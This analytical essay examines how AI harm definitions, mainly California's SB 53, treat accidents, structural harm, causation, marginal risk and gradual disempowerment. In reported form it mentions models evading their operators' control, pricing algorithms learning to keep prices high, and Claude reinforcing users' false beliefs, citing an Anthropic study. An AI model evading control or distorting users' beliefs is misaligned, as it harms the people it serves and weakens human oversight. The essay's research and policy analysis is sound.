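Researchers disagree about how far engineers can prevent such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* rejects Perrow's pessimism and argues that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of them, for example by simplifying the system or loosening the links between its parts. If Perrow is right, some systems may be too dangerous to hand over to AI, whereas Leveson's approach favours redesigning them. In either case, an assessor needs to examine the system, and looking only for conduct that resembles murder would reveal little about it.

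The blackout case has a precedent in ordinary software. On August 14, 2003, a software bug stopped the alarms in the control room of an Ohio utility. Its operators did not realise that power lines were failing after touching overgrown trees, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force reported estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion in total. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone, well above SB 53's casualty threshold.

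Automation also contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. On each aircraft, a single sensor gave false readings, and a flight-control program responded as its designers had specified, by repeatedly pushing the nose down. American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government over what its employees had told regulators, and did not charge it with homicide.

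If a frontier model had behaved like the Boeing program, its conduct would have been hard to describe as murder. A lawyer might argue that the model evaded the pilots' control, since they were fighting to keep the nose up. A developer could answer that the model was following its design. SB 53 does not settle who would be right.

### Harm that breaks no law

*Book Review*, a review of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, notes that his theory excludes pollution from burning fossil fuels because this harm is diffuse and happens by design. AI systems can likewise cause serious harm while working legally and as their owners intend.

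Suppose a drug company lets a frontier model decide which medicines to make. The model stops production of an unprofitable drug that has no substitute, after the company gives regulators any notice the law requires. 300 patients die before another manufacturer can replace the drug. A human executive who made the same decision would normally have committed no crime, so the decision does not meet SB 53's crime item, even if the developer could easily have foreseen the deaths.

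SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity goes further than the crime item because it removes risks that would otherwise count, such as a lawful federal cyberattack. The laws of war allow some attacks that are expected to kill civilians, if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage, so a lawful operation can kill far more than 50 people.

The US Constitution limits states' power to regulate the federal government, which is a good reason to be cautious. But SB 53 places its duties on developers, and requiring a company to assess a model before selling it to an agency would interfere less directly than telling the agency how to use it.

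The exclusion also depends on a legal judgement that developers may be unable to make. O'Keefe et al. imagine a president who orders military AI agents to assassinate an election opponent. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe et al. point out that the order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution, so the federal exclusion should not apply to it. In a less obvious case, government lawyers might approve a secret operation that a court later finds illegal. A developer assessing the model beforehand would know neither the details of the operation nor how the court would rule.

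### The defence of crime categories

Crime categories have the advantage of settled meanings. A developer's lawyer can look up how courts have interpreted theft or extortion, but "grave harms" has no comparable case law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, from an online law textbook, explains that the Model Penal Code reduced the possible states of mind to four so that courts would know how to interpret them. The four terms replaced words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning.

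Settled meanings also serve the principle of fair notice, that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. SB 53 reflects this principle elsewhere by requiring California's Department of Technology, in its annual review of which developers the Act covers, to consider whether a company could tell in advance that it would be covered.

The law is less certain when the defendant is a machine. California's murder law still depends on malice, a term much like those the Code replaced. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, notes that critics have long found the traditional terms "general intent" and "specific intent" vague and confusing. Modern jury instructions solve much of this problem for human defendants by defining malice step by step. But those steps include what the defendant knew, and the law is not settled on when an AI model knows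 that its actions endanger life.

Safety law often does not require intent. Under American product liability law, a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, even if the manufacturer meant no harm. Gervais and Nay write that courts are increasingly willing to apply this law to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death case, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product.

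Product liability mainly compensates people after an injury, so it is an incomplete model for a law about assessing risks in advance. Other safety rules apply before anyone is hurt. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures applies whether or not the failure would involve a crime. After the 2003 blackout, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the power grid. Regulators can fine a utility for breaking those standards without proving that anyone meant to cause a blackout.

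A utility that buys a model may know little about how the developer trained it or under what conditions it makes mistakes. This would weaken the argument, which a defender of SB 53 could make, that energy regulators already deal with blackouts and understand the grid far better than an AI developer does.

Criminal law relaxes the requirement of a guilty mind when the penalty is light. The Model Penal Code allows absolute liability, which requires no fault, but generally treats the resulting offence as a "violation", which is less serious than a crime and carries no prison sentence. The usual reason for requiring intent is to avoid punishing people who are not to blame. But SB 53 uses its list of crimes to decide which dangers a company must study, and a company can study the risk of a blackout even if nobody would be guilty of causing one.

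## Causation, marginal risk and structural harm

A harm definition that doesn't require intent can still leave out a catastrophe if it counts only harm that one developer's model causes. Such a definition often excludes structural harm, which comes from interactions among many actors and systems, with no single one responsible.

### From structural violence to AI risk

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung developed the idea for peace research in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969), where he argued that defining violence as intentional bodily harm is too narrow. He defined it as whatever keeps people's physical or mental condition below what the knowledge and resources of their time would allow. He counted a death from tuberculosis in his own day as violence because doctors could have prevented it, but not one in the eighteenth century, when it may have been unavoidable.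 He called violence personal if a particular person commits it, and structural if nobody does and the harm comes from how a society distributes power and resources.

Galtung warned that ethical systems directed against intended violence might be "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", but he also called it a fallacy to attend only to structural violence. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady later objected that using the word "violence" so broadly lumps together problems that need different remedies. *Structural Violence*, a defence of Galtung, argues that a careful reading of his work answers Coady's criticisms. Coady's objection is a good reason to give structural harm its own heading in a harm taxonomy, but it doesn't justify leaving structural harm out.

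In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young illustrates "structural injustice" with the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a new owner is converting her building. Flats near her job cost too much, and living further away means paying for a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. Sandy may become homeless even though everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently.

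Courts usually assign responsibility by asking who was at fault, and in Sandy's case nobody was. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, had already proposed an alternative, the "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. A later version of the essay, with the same title, applied the model to the international clothing trade.

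Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought structural thinking to AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one malicious user or careless engineer who could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

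One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. AI could help a country track its rivals' missiles and submarines, and a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then strike first in a crisis. AI would have made that war more likely, even if no AI systems were involved in it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would probably exclude such a war, however many people it killed, because the definition requires a model to help with a weapon, carry out an attack or listed crime, or evade control.

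The categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash was an accident, but commercial pressure made it more likely. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. An assessor can list such a risk under two headings. Omitting the structural heading is a bigger problem than overlap, because some risks fit nowhere else.

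### Foreseeability, contribution and baselines

Harm definitions can include three kinds of causal condition:

- **Foreseeability:** the developer could have anticipated the harm.
- **Contribution:** the developer's own model or conduct would help to bring the harm about. SB 53 requires it to "materially contribute".
- **Comparison with a baseline:** the harm would be less likely or less serious without the model.

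Structural harm can fail the foreseeability condition because a developer may know its own customers' plans but not those of its rivals' customers. It may also fail the contribution condition, depending on how strictly a court reads that condition. The strictest common reading is the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it.

Courts sometimes relax the but-for test. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with other fires before burning a man's property. The railway could argue that the property would have burned anyway, but the state's Supreme Court held that it was still liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. "Materially contribute" sounds more like this standard than a but-for test, but SB 53 does not define the phrase.

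The EU's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is also partly causal, because it ties the risk to what the most advanced models can do. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on finance, in which researchers look for risk in the interactions between institutions. For example, if several banks used models trained on similar data, the models could all sell at once in a crisis and deepen the fall in prices, even if each model was safe on its own and none was especially advanced.

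### Ten firms that automate

Suppose ten firms distribute a country's food, and each lets an AI model manage its warehouses. The models save money by holding very little stock. The country can get through a sudden shortage only if at least five firms keep full warehouses. None does, so when a shortage comes, thousands of people starve to death.

Write xᵢ = 1 if firm i automates and xᵢ = 0 if it does not. The harm occurs if

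x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 6.

If any one firm had kept its full warehouses, the other nine would still have automated and the same people would have died. So no single firm is a but-for cause of the deaths. Each developer that supplied only one firm could truthfully say that its model made no difference.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. It is a difficulty for the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, give the example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so the victim would still have died if only one person had fired, and on the counterfactual account neither shot harms the victim.

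One response, which builds on Parfit's idea of the smallest group that could have prevented a harm, is that the shots harm the victim together. In one version, a group of events harms someone if the person would have been better off if none of the events had happened, and the same is not true of any smaller group within it. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a bird singing nearby. In the food example, any five firms form such a group, because if those five had not automated, only five would have, so there are 252 such groups.

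Oddly, the rule does not count all ten firms together as a harmful group, because they contain smaller groups that pass the test. The philosopher Neil Feit therefore also counts combinations of harmful groups as harmful. Carlson and colleagues reply with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured the headache, but two cure it and also give him mild heartburn. Each pill harms him, since he would have been better off without it, so on Feit's rule the two together harm him. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so the pair also benefits him overall, a contradiction that Carlson and colleagues consider fatal.

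An assessor can see that the ten firms' automation is dangerous without resolving this dispute. The dispute becomes a practical problem when a statute requires the assessor to first attribute the danger to one model.

Estimating risk in advance does not always help. Suppose one firm expects each of the other nine to automate with an independent probability of 50%. Automating would then raise the chance of famine from about 25% to 50%. If the probability for each of the others is 90%, automating would raise the chance of famine only from 99.2% to 99.9%. A firm that considers only how much its own decision adds to the risk would therefore worry less as famine became almost certain.

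### Measuring harm against a default

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for AI systems to take it into account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, kept the counterfactual account but compared each action with a chosen default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If U is how well things turn out for the person, the harm in a given case is

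max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

The expected harm of an action is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen. Taking the maximum with zero means that benefits to some people cannot cancel harm to others.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues say this explains why doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

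In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agree with the doctors but calculate the harm differently. They compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and conclude that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% is calculated this way: 20% of patients die under Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them.

The choice of baseline therefore changes Treatment 1's harm from zero to 16%. An AI developer faces a similar choice. A medical model that saves many lives may cause almost no harm compared with having no model at all, but hundreds of deaths compared with a safer version the developer could have released instead.

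In their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give another reason to be careful about defaults. They point out that on Richens's approach, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines, which are the natural default, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the drug, the harm is zero. If a definition used normal industry practice as its default, an AI developer that did what its competitors did would likewise never count as causing harm.

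Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms a person if the person ends up below that level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, an assessor may hold some actual facts fixed. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so under the simple counterfactual account, the bombing did not harm them. But the rebels did not kill them. If the assessor holds that fact fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing harmed them.

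AI developers sometimes argue that if they did not release a dangerous model, a competitor soon would. If someone used the released model to kill people, a simple counterfactual test might clear its developer, because the competitor's model would have led to the same deaths. Beckers and colleagues' test would not clear the developer, because the competitor's model did not kill anyone. Richens and colleagues can reach the same result by counting only the direct path from an action to the outcome, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the causal model choose the paths that give the desired answer. Beckers and colleagues' method also leaves room for choice, because people can disagree about the default level of well-being.

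Holding facts fixed does not solve the case of the ten firms, because all ten automated. Under the newer definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, any five firms together are a cause, and each firm is only part of one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports a suggestion from Joseph Halpern, one of those colleagues, to count being part of a cause as being a cause, which would make each of the ten firms a cause.

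The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which Halpern (2014) compares with his own approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also counts the firms as causes. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any six automated firms are enough to cause the famine, and each of the six is necessary for that set to be sufficient. If a court read "materially contribute" in this way, the structure of the harm would not prevent it from counting.

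Researchers who study AI agents have not settled on one way to define harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives both a causal and a counterfactual definition, each relative to a baseline.

### How much responsibility each firm has

If every small contributor counts as a cause, a firm that barely mattered gets the same label as one that decided the outcome. Chockler and Halpern therefore measure responsibility by degrees in *Responsibility and Blame*. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event.

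If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. In the food example, four of the other firms would have to keep their warehouses before a given firm became decisive, so each firm's responsibility is 1/(4 + 1), or 1/5.

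| Firms that automate | Changes needed before one firm is decisive | Responsibility of each firm | Sum over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |

These figures add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total, and they fall as more firms automate. If a law required an assessment only from firms whose responsibility was at least one quarter, it would cover all nine firms when nine automated, but none when all ten did.

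*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proposes dividing responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that considers every order in which the players could join a group and averages how much each one adds. Since the ten firms are interchangeable, each would get one tenth. Players in unequal positions can get different shares. In the paper's example, a group is responsible if it contains player 3 and at least one of players 1 and 2. Chockler and Halpern would give each of the three players one half. The Shapley value is two thirds for player 3 and one sixth for each of the others, which better reflects that nobody can replace player 3. An AI company whose model runs in every firm's warehouse could be in player 3's position.

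Chockler and Halpern define blame as a separate measure that depends on what an agent knew or should have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth. Blame in this sense comes close to a foreseeability condition. Neither responsibility nor blame depends on what an agent intended, so both can apply to AI developers that meant no harm.

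A developer could reasonably object to any duty based on such small shares. It controls only its own model and cannot order nine rival companies to keep more food in their warehouses. Governments can, and they already have competition authorities, central banks and food safety agencies to manage risks across whole industries. This is a strong argument against making one developer prevent a structural harm or pay for all of it. It is a weaker argument against a duty to assess the harm, because the developer may be able to find out how many firms use its model and what the model does in a shortage, which governments may not know.

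### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A model's marginal risk for a given harm is the risk of that harm with the model minus the risk without it. OpenAI's safety framework has a criterion of this kind, called "net new".

The main reason to use marginal risk is to avoid attributing to a model the risk that search engines already pose. If a chatbot repeats a dangerous recipe that anyone can find in a library, it may have added almost nothing to the danger. Without a comparison, a developer might spend its safety budget on blocking such answers while neglecting tasks on which the model does help an attacker. The comparison also requires researchers to provide better evidence. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of openly released models, and found that much of the earlier research had not compared those models with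 existing technology.

The result depends on what the baseline includes. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1%, and the rule is that no release may add more than 5 percentage points. Five developers release models one after another, and each adds 2 points. If every developer counts the earlier models as existing technology, the baseline rises with each release:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the original baseline |
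|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each of the five releases passes, and all five assessments could be accurate, but together the releases add 10 percentage points, twice the limit for a single release. If the baseline had been fixed at the original 1%, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

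Galtung's baseline also moves. As medicine improves, more deaths become avoidable, so more count as violence. A moving baseline for marginal risk instead makes less count as harm, because assessors judge each new danger against a background that already includes the earlier ones.

A fixed baseline can be unfair to latecomers. The third developer adds exactly as much risk as each of the first two, and it cannot withdraw their models. Blocking only the third release would protect the companies that had used up the limit. A regulator could instead share the limit among all developers. The US Clean Air Act is a precedent. In areas with clean air, it sets a baseline pollution level and limits how far new and expanded plants may together raise it. Each large new plant has to show that its emissions, added to those of others, stay within the limit.

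Air monitors can measure pollution far more precisely than anyone can estimate the chance of a biological attack, and the margin of error in such an estimate may well exceed 2 points. This uncertainty makes a shared limit hard to enforce, though a limit on each release has the same problem. Beckers and colleagues add that people sometimes treat small probabilities as zero, in which case a long series of small increases might never prompt anyone to act.

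SB 53 partly avoids a moving baseline, because its exclusion for public information does not count information from other foundation models as public. But if someone posts a rival chatbot's answer on a public website, the developer could argue that the information is now available without a foundation model.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Structural harms are often hard to measure. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, cancelling some of the saving. The paper says that quantifying such risks is uncertain. Petrol prices are easier to study because German stations must report every price change to a public authority.

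The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used this data in a 2020 working paper on pricing algorithms, which became widely available to German stations around 2017. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how much it changed them, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, they used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

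Adopting the software raised average profit margins by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. The result was clearest in markets with exactly two stations, where margins did not change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the algorithms had gradually learned not to undercut each other. The study inferred which stations had adopted the software and did not observe the algorithms directly, so this explanation is less certain than the rise in margins.

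Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so the cost to each driver was modest and far from catastrophic. But the study shows how systems that look harmless alone can cause harm in combination. An assessor who tested the software at one station while its rival still set prices by hand would have found no effect.

Marginal risk also gives a strange result here, because it attributes the entire 28% increase in margins to the second station to adopt, although both did the same thing. The Shapley value would assign 14 points to each. Unlike the ten food distributors, each petrol station passes the but-for test once both have adopted, because margins would not have risen if either had kept setting prices by hand. A court could therefore later treat both stations as causes, even though an assessment when the first station adopted would have found no added risk.

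Competition law usually prohibits high prices only when companies have agreed or coordinated in some way, so it may not cover two algorithms that independently learn to keep prices high. A supplier that sold the pricing software to two competing stations could have compared their margins before and after they adopted it, but an assessment limited to the effect of each sale would not have required the supplier to consider the stations together.

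## Gradual disempowerment as a test of harm definitions

Gradual disempowerment is also a structural harm, but it is harder to measure than petrol prices because nobody records how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. If the researchers who warn about it are right, it would be among the worst outcomes AI could cause, yet it fails several of the scope conditions in SB 53.

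### The argument in six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and capabilities only improved step by step. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
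2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
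5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Businesses serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work might leave people without other tasks to move into, and workers would then no longer receive most of the income.

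Governments have also depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave governments reasons to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also ran its police and army, the government would no longer need human officers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

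The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could sustain such an ideology without those communities. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

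Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, where they could become training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same persona with a little prompting. Sydney has done little harm, but it spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

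Using one of the three systems to correct another can create a new problem in the first, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens depend on the state at a time when the state needed them less.

They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, and may even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. A harm definition based on deaths could cover only the absolute kind.

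### Earlier accounts of slow catastrophe

Paul Christiano had described something similar in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to "get what we can measure". For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As institutions rely on such systems, they pursue what is measured and gradually lose sight of what people wanted. Christiano also warned of AI systems that seek influence for themselves and could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

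Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on any AI system seeking influence. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post defending the thesis, says that readers often mistake the argument for Christiano's story.

In *Two types of AI existential risk*, circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a more general distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, dire event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk consists of less severe harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that slowly weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

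Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no trigger, but Kasirzadeh's has one that gives the collapse a date, so it is slightly easier to fit into a harm definition. Even so, if the trigger were a modest cyberattack, an assessor who tested whether a model could carry it out might rate the danger as low, since a healthy society would recover within days. To see the danger, the assessor would have to examine how fragile society had already become.

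Some recent taxonomies cover slow harms. Grey and Segerie adopt Kasirzadeh's distinction, and their accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentration of power and "enfeeblement" (growing dependence on AI for thinking). They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and they classify permanent disempowerment as an existential risk, a more serious category.

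The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts the same dangers differently, putting slowly accumulating effects on work and education under "social cognition and structural risks". Its separate class for catastrophic and existential risks mainly covers loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. An assessor who followed this scheme would probably file gradual disempowerment under the milder heading, even if it could end in catastrophe.

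For harms that accumulate, the conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment, because there is more time to intervene. This advice is sensible for unemployment but less reassuring for disempowerment, because people could lose the means to intervene during that time.

### Which conditions exclude it

Suppose that over 20 years American companies hand hiring, investment and product decisions to AI, because those that refuse lose customers. Federal agencies use it to draft rules and weigh public comments. Most people get their news, advice and much of their companionship from it. Every system does what its owner asks, and people are richer and safer than before. Elections still happen on schedule, but policy hardly changes no matter who wins, because nobody in office understands the systems well enough to overrule them.

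The table applies SB 53's conditions to this case.

| Condition | This case | Enough to exclude it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Researchers have described the outcome, but a developer could call it too uncertain | Perhaps |
| Material contribution by the developer's model | Many models contribute and none is decisive | Perhaps |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nobody suffers an injury and no property is damaged or lost | Yes |
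| Single incident | The harm arises from 20 years of ordinary decisions | Yes |
| Weapon, cyberattack, listed crime or evasion of control | The models act lawfully and obey their owners and users | Yes |
| No exclusion applies | The exclusion for lawful federal activity covers what the agencies do | No, only part of it |

Each of three conditions would exclude the case on its own. If California repealed only the single-incident rule, developers would still have no duty to assess this outcome. The legislature would have to change all three, and courts would still have to accept that one model among many can contribute materially. By comparison, the medical model whose separate errors killed 2,000 patients a year failed only two conditions, the single-incident rule and the list of conduct.

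Absolute disempowerment would eventually pass the casualty threshold, because people would die if they could not afford food. But the deaths would be spread over years and no model would have attacked anyone, so the other two conditions would still exclude them.

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of control, but SB 53's item on evading control covers only a model that escapes the control of its own developer or user. In gradual disempowerment, the public loses control of what all the systems do together, even though each owner controls its own. The EU Code's loss-of-control risk has the same limit because it also concerns control of a model.

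The EU's open-ended search for other risks is more promising, since the Code's examples include concentration of power. A developer could still argue that the harm does not depend on high-impact capabilities. That argument is less convincing here than it was for the ten food distributors, because Kulveit and colleagues' thesis depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, while the distributors' warehouses needed only fairly ordinary AI.

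The lack of a date is also a problem for reporting rules. California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered, and it would not start on any day in those 20 years.

### What people delegate to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

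The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test with so few levels, so the rates are rough.

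Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of organised surveillance. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers estimated that a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

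The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. For instance, some sent a message that Claude had drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

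In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where the signs of harm often included regret. A company that relied on complaints to find this kind of harm would miss much of it.

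Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not explain why. The mix of people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

The study does not measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over months, and it covered only one company's chatbot. Its definition also deliberately excludes some lost skills, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. More importantly, a worker whose employer replaces them with AI may never talk to a chatbot about it, in which case the study would miss their loss of influence.

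Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment could be linked. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If what they produce with AI does not reflect their own values, important work could become less aligned with human values while people still appeared to be doing it. The study provides evidence that some people hand over personal decisions to AI in this way, but not that workplaces or governments do.

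### Testing assistants one answer at a time

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI models directly. Their benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, uses 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and they ran it on 25 models from five developers. A second AI model scored each answer by starting at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. The average scores were low to moderate:

| Behaviour | Average score |
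|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. Newer ones asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to 12–24% for Claude 4. Developers can therefore train models to support human agency in these ways, but they do not always keep doing so.

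The scores depend on disputable judgements about what agency is. For example, a model loses points if it agrees to be a user's companion, although some people would say that respecting the user's agency means letting them choose one. The researchers asked 468 people to rate a sample of 900 answers. The AI judge agreed moderately with their average rating (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual raters agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32). An assessor could use the benchmark to compare models' habits, but a particular score would be a poor legal threshold.

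Each test is a single exchange with a simulated user, so the benchmark does not measure dependence that grows over months or what happens when organisations adopt a model. An assistant could score perfectly on all six behaviours even if a company used it to replace every manager who could have overruled it.

### Measuring influence across a society

Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking society more directly, using measures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers such indicators.

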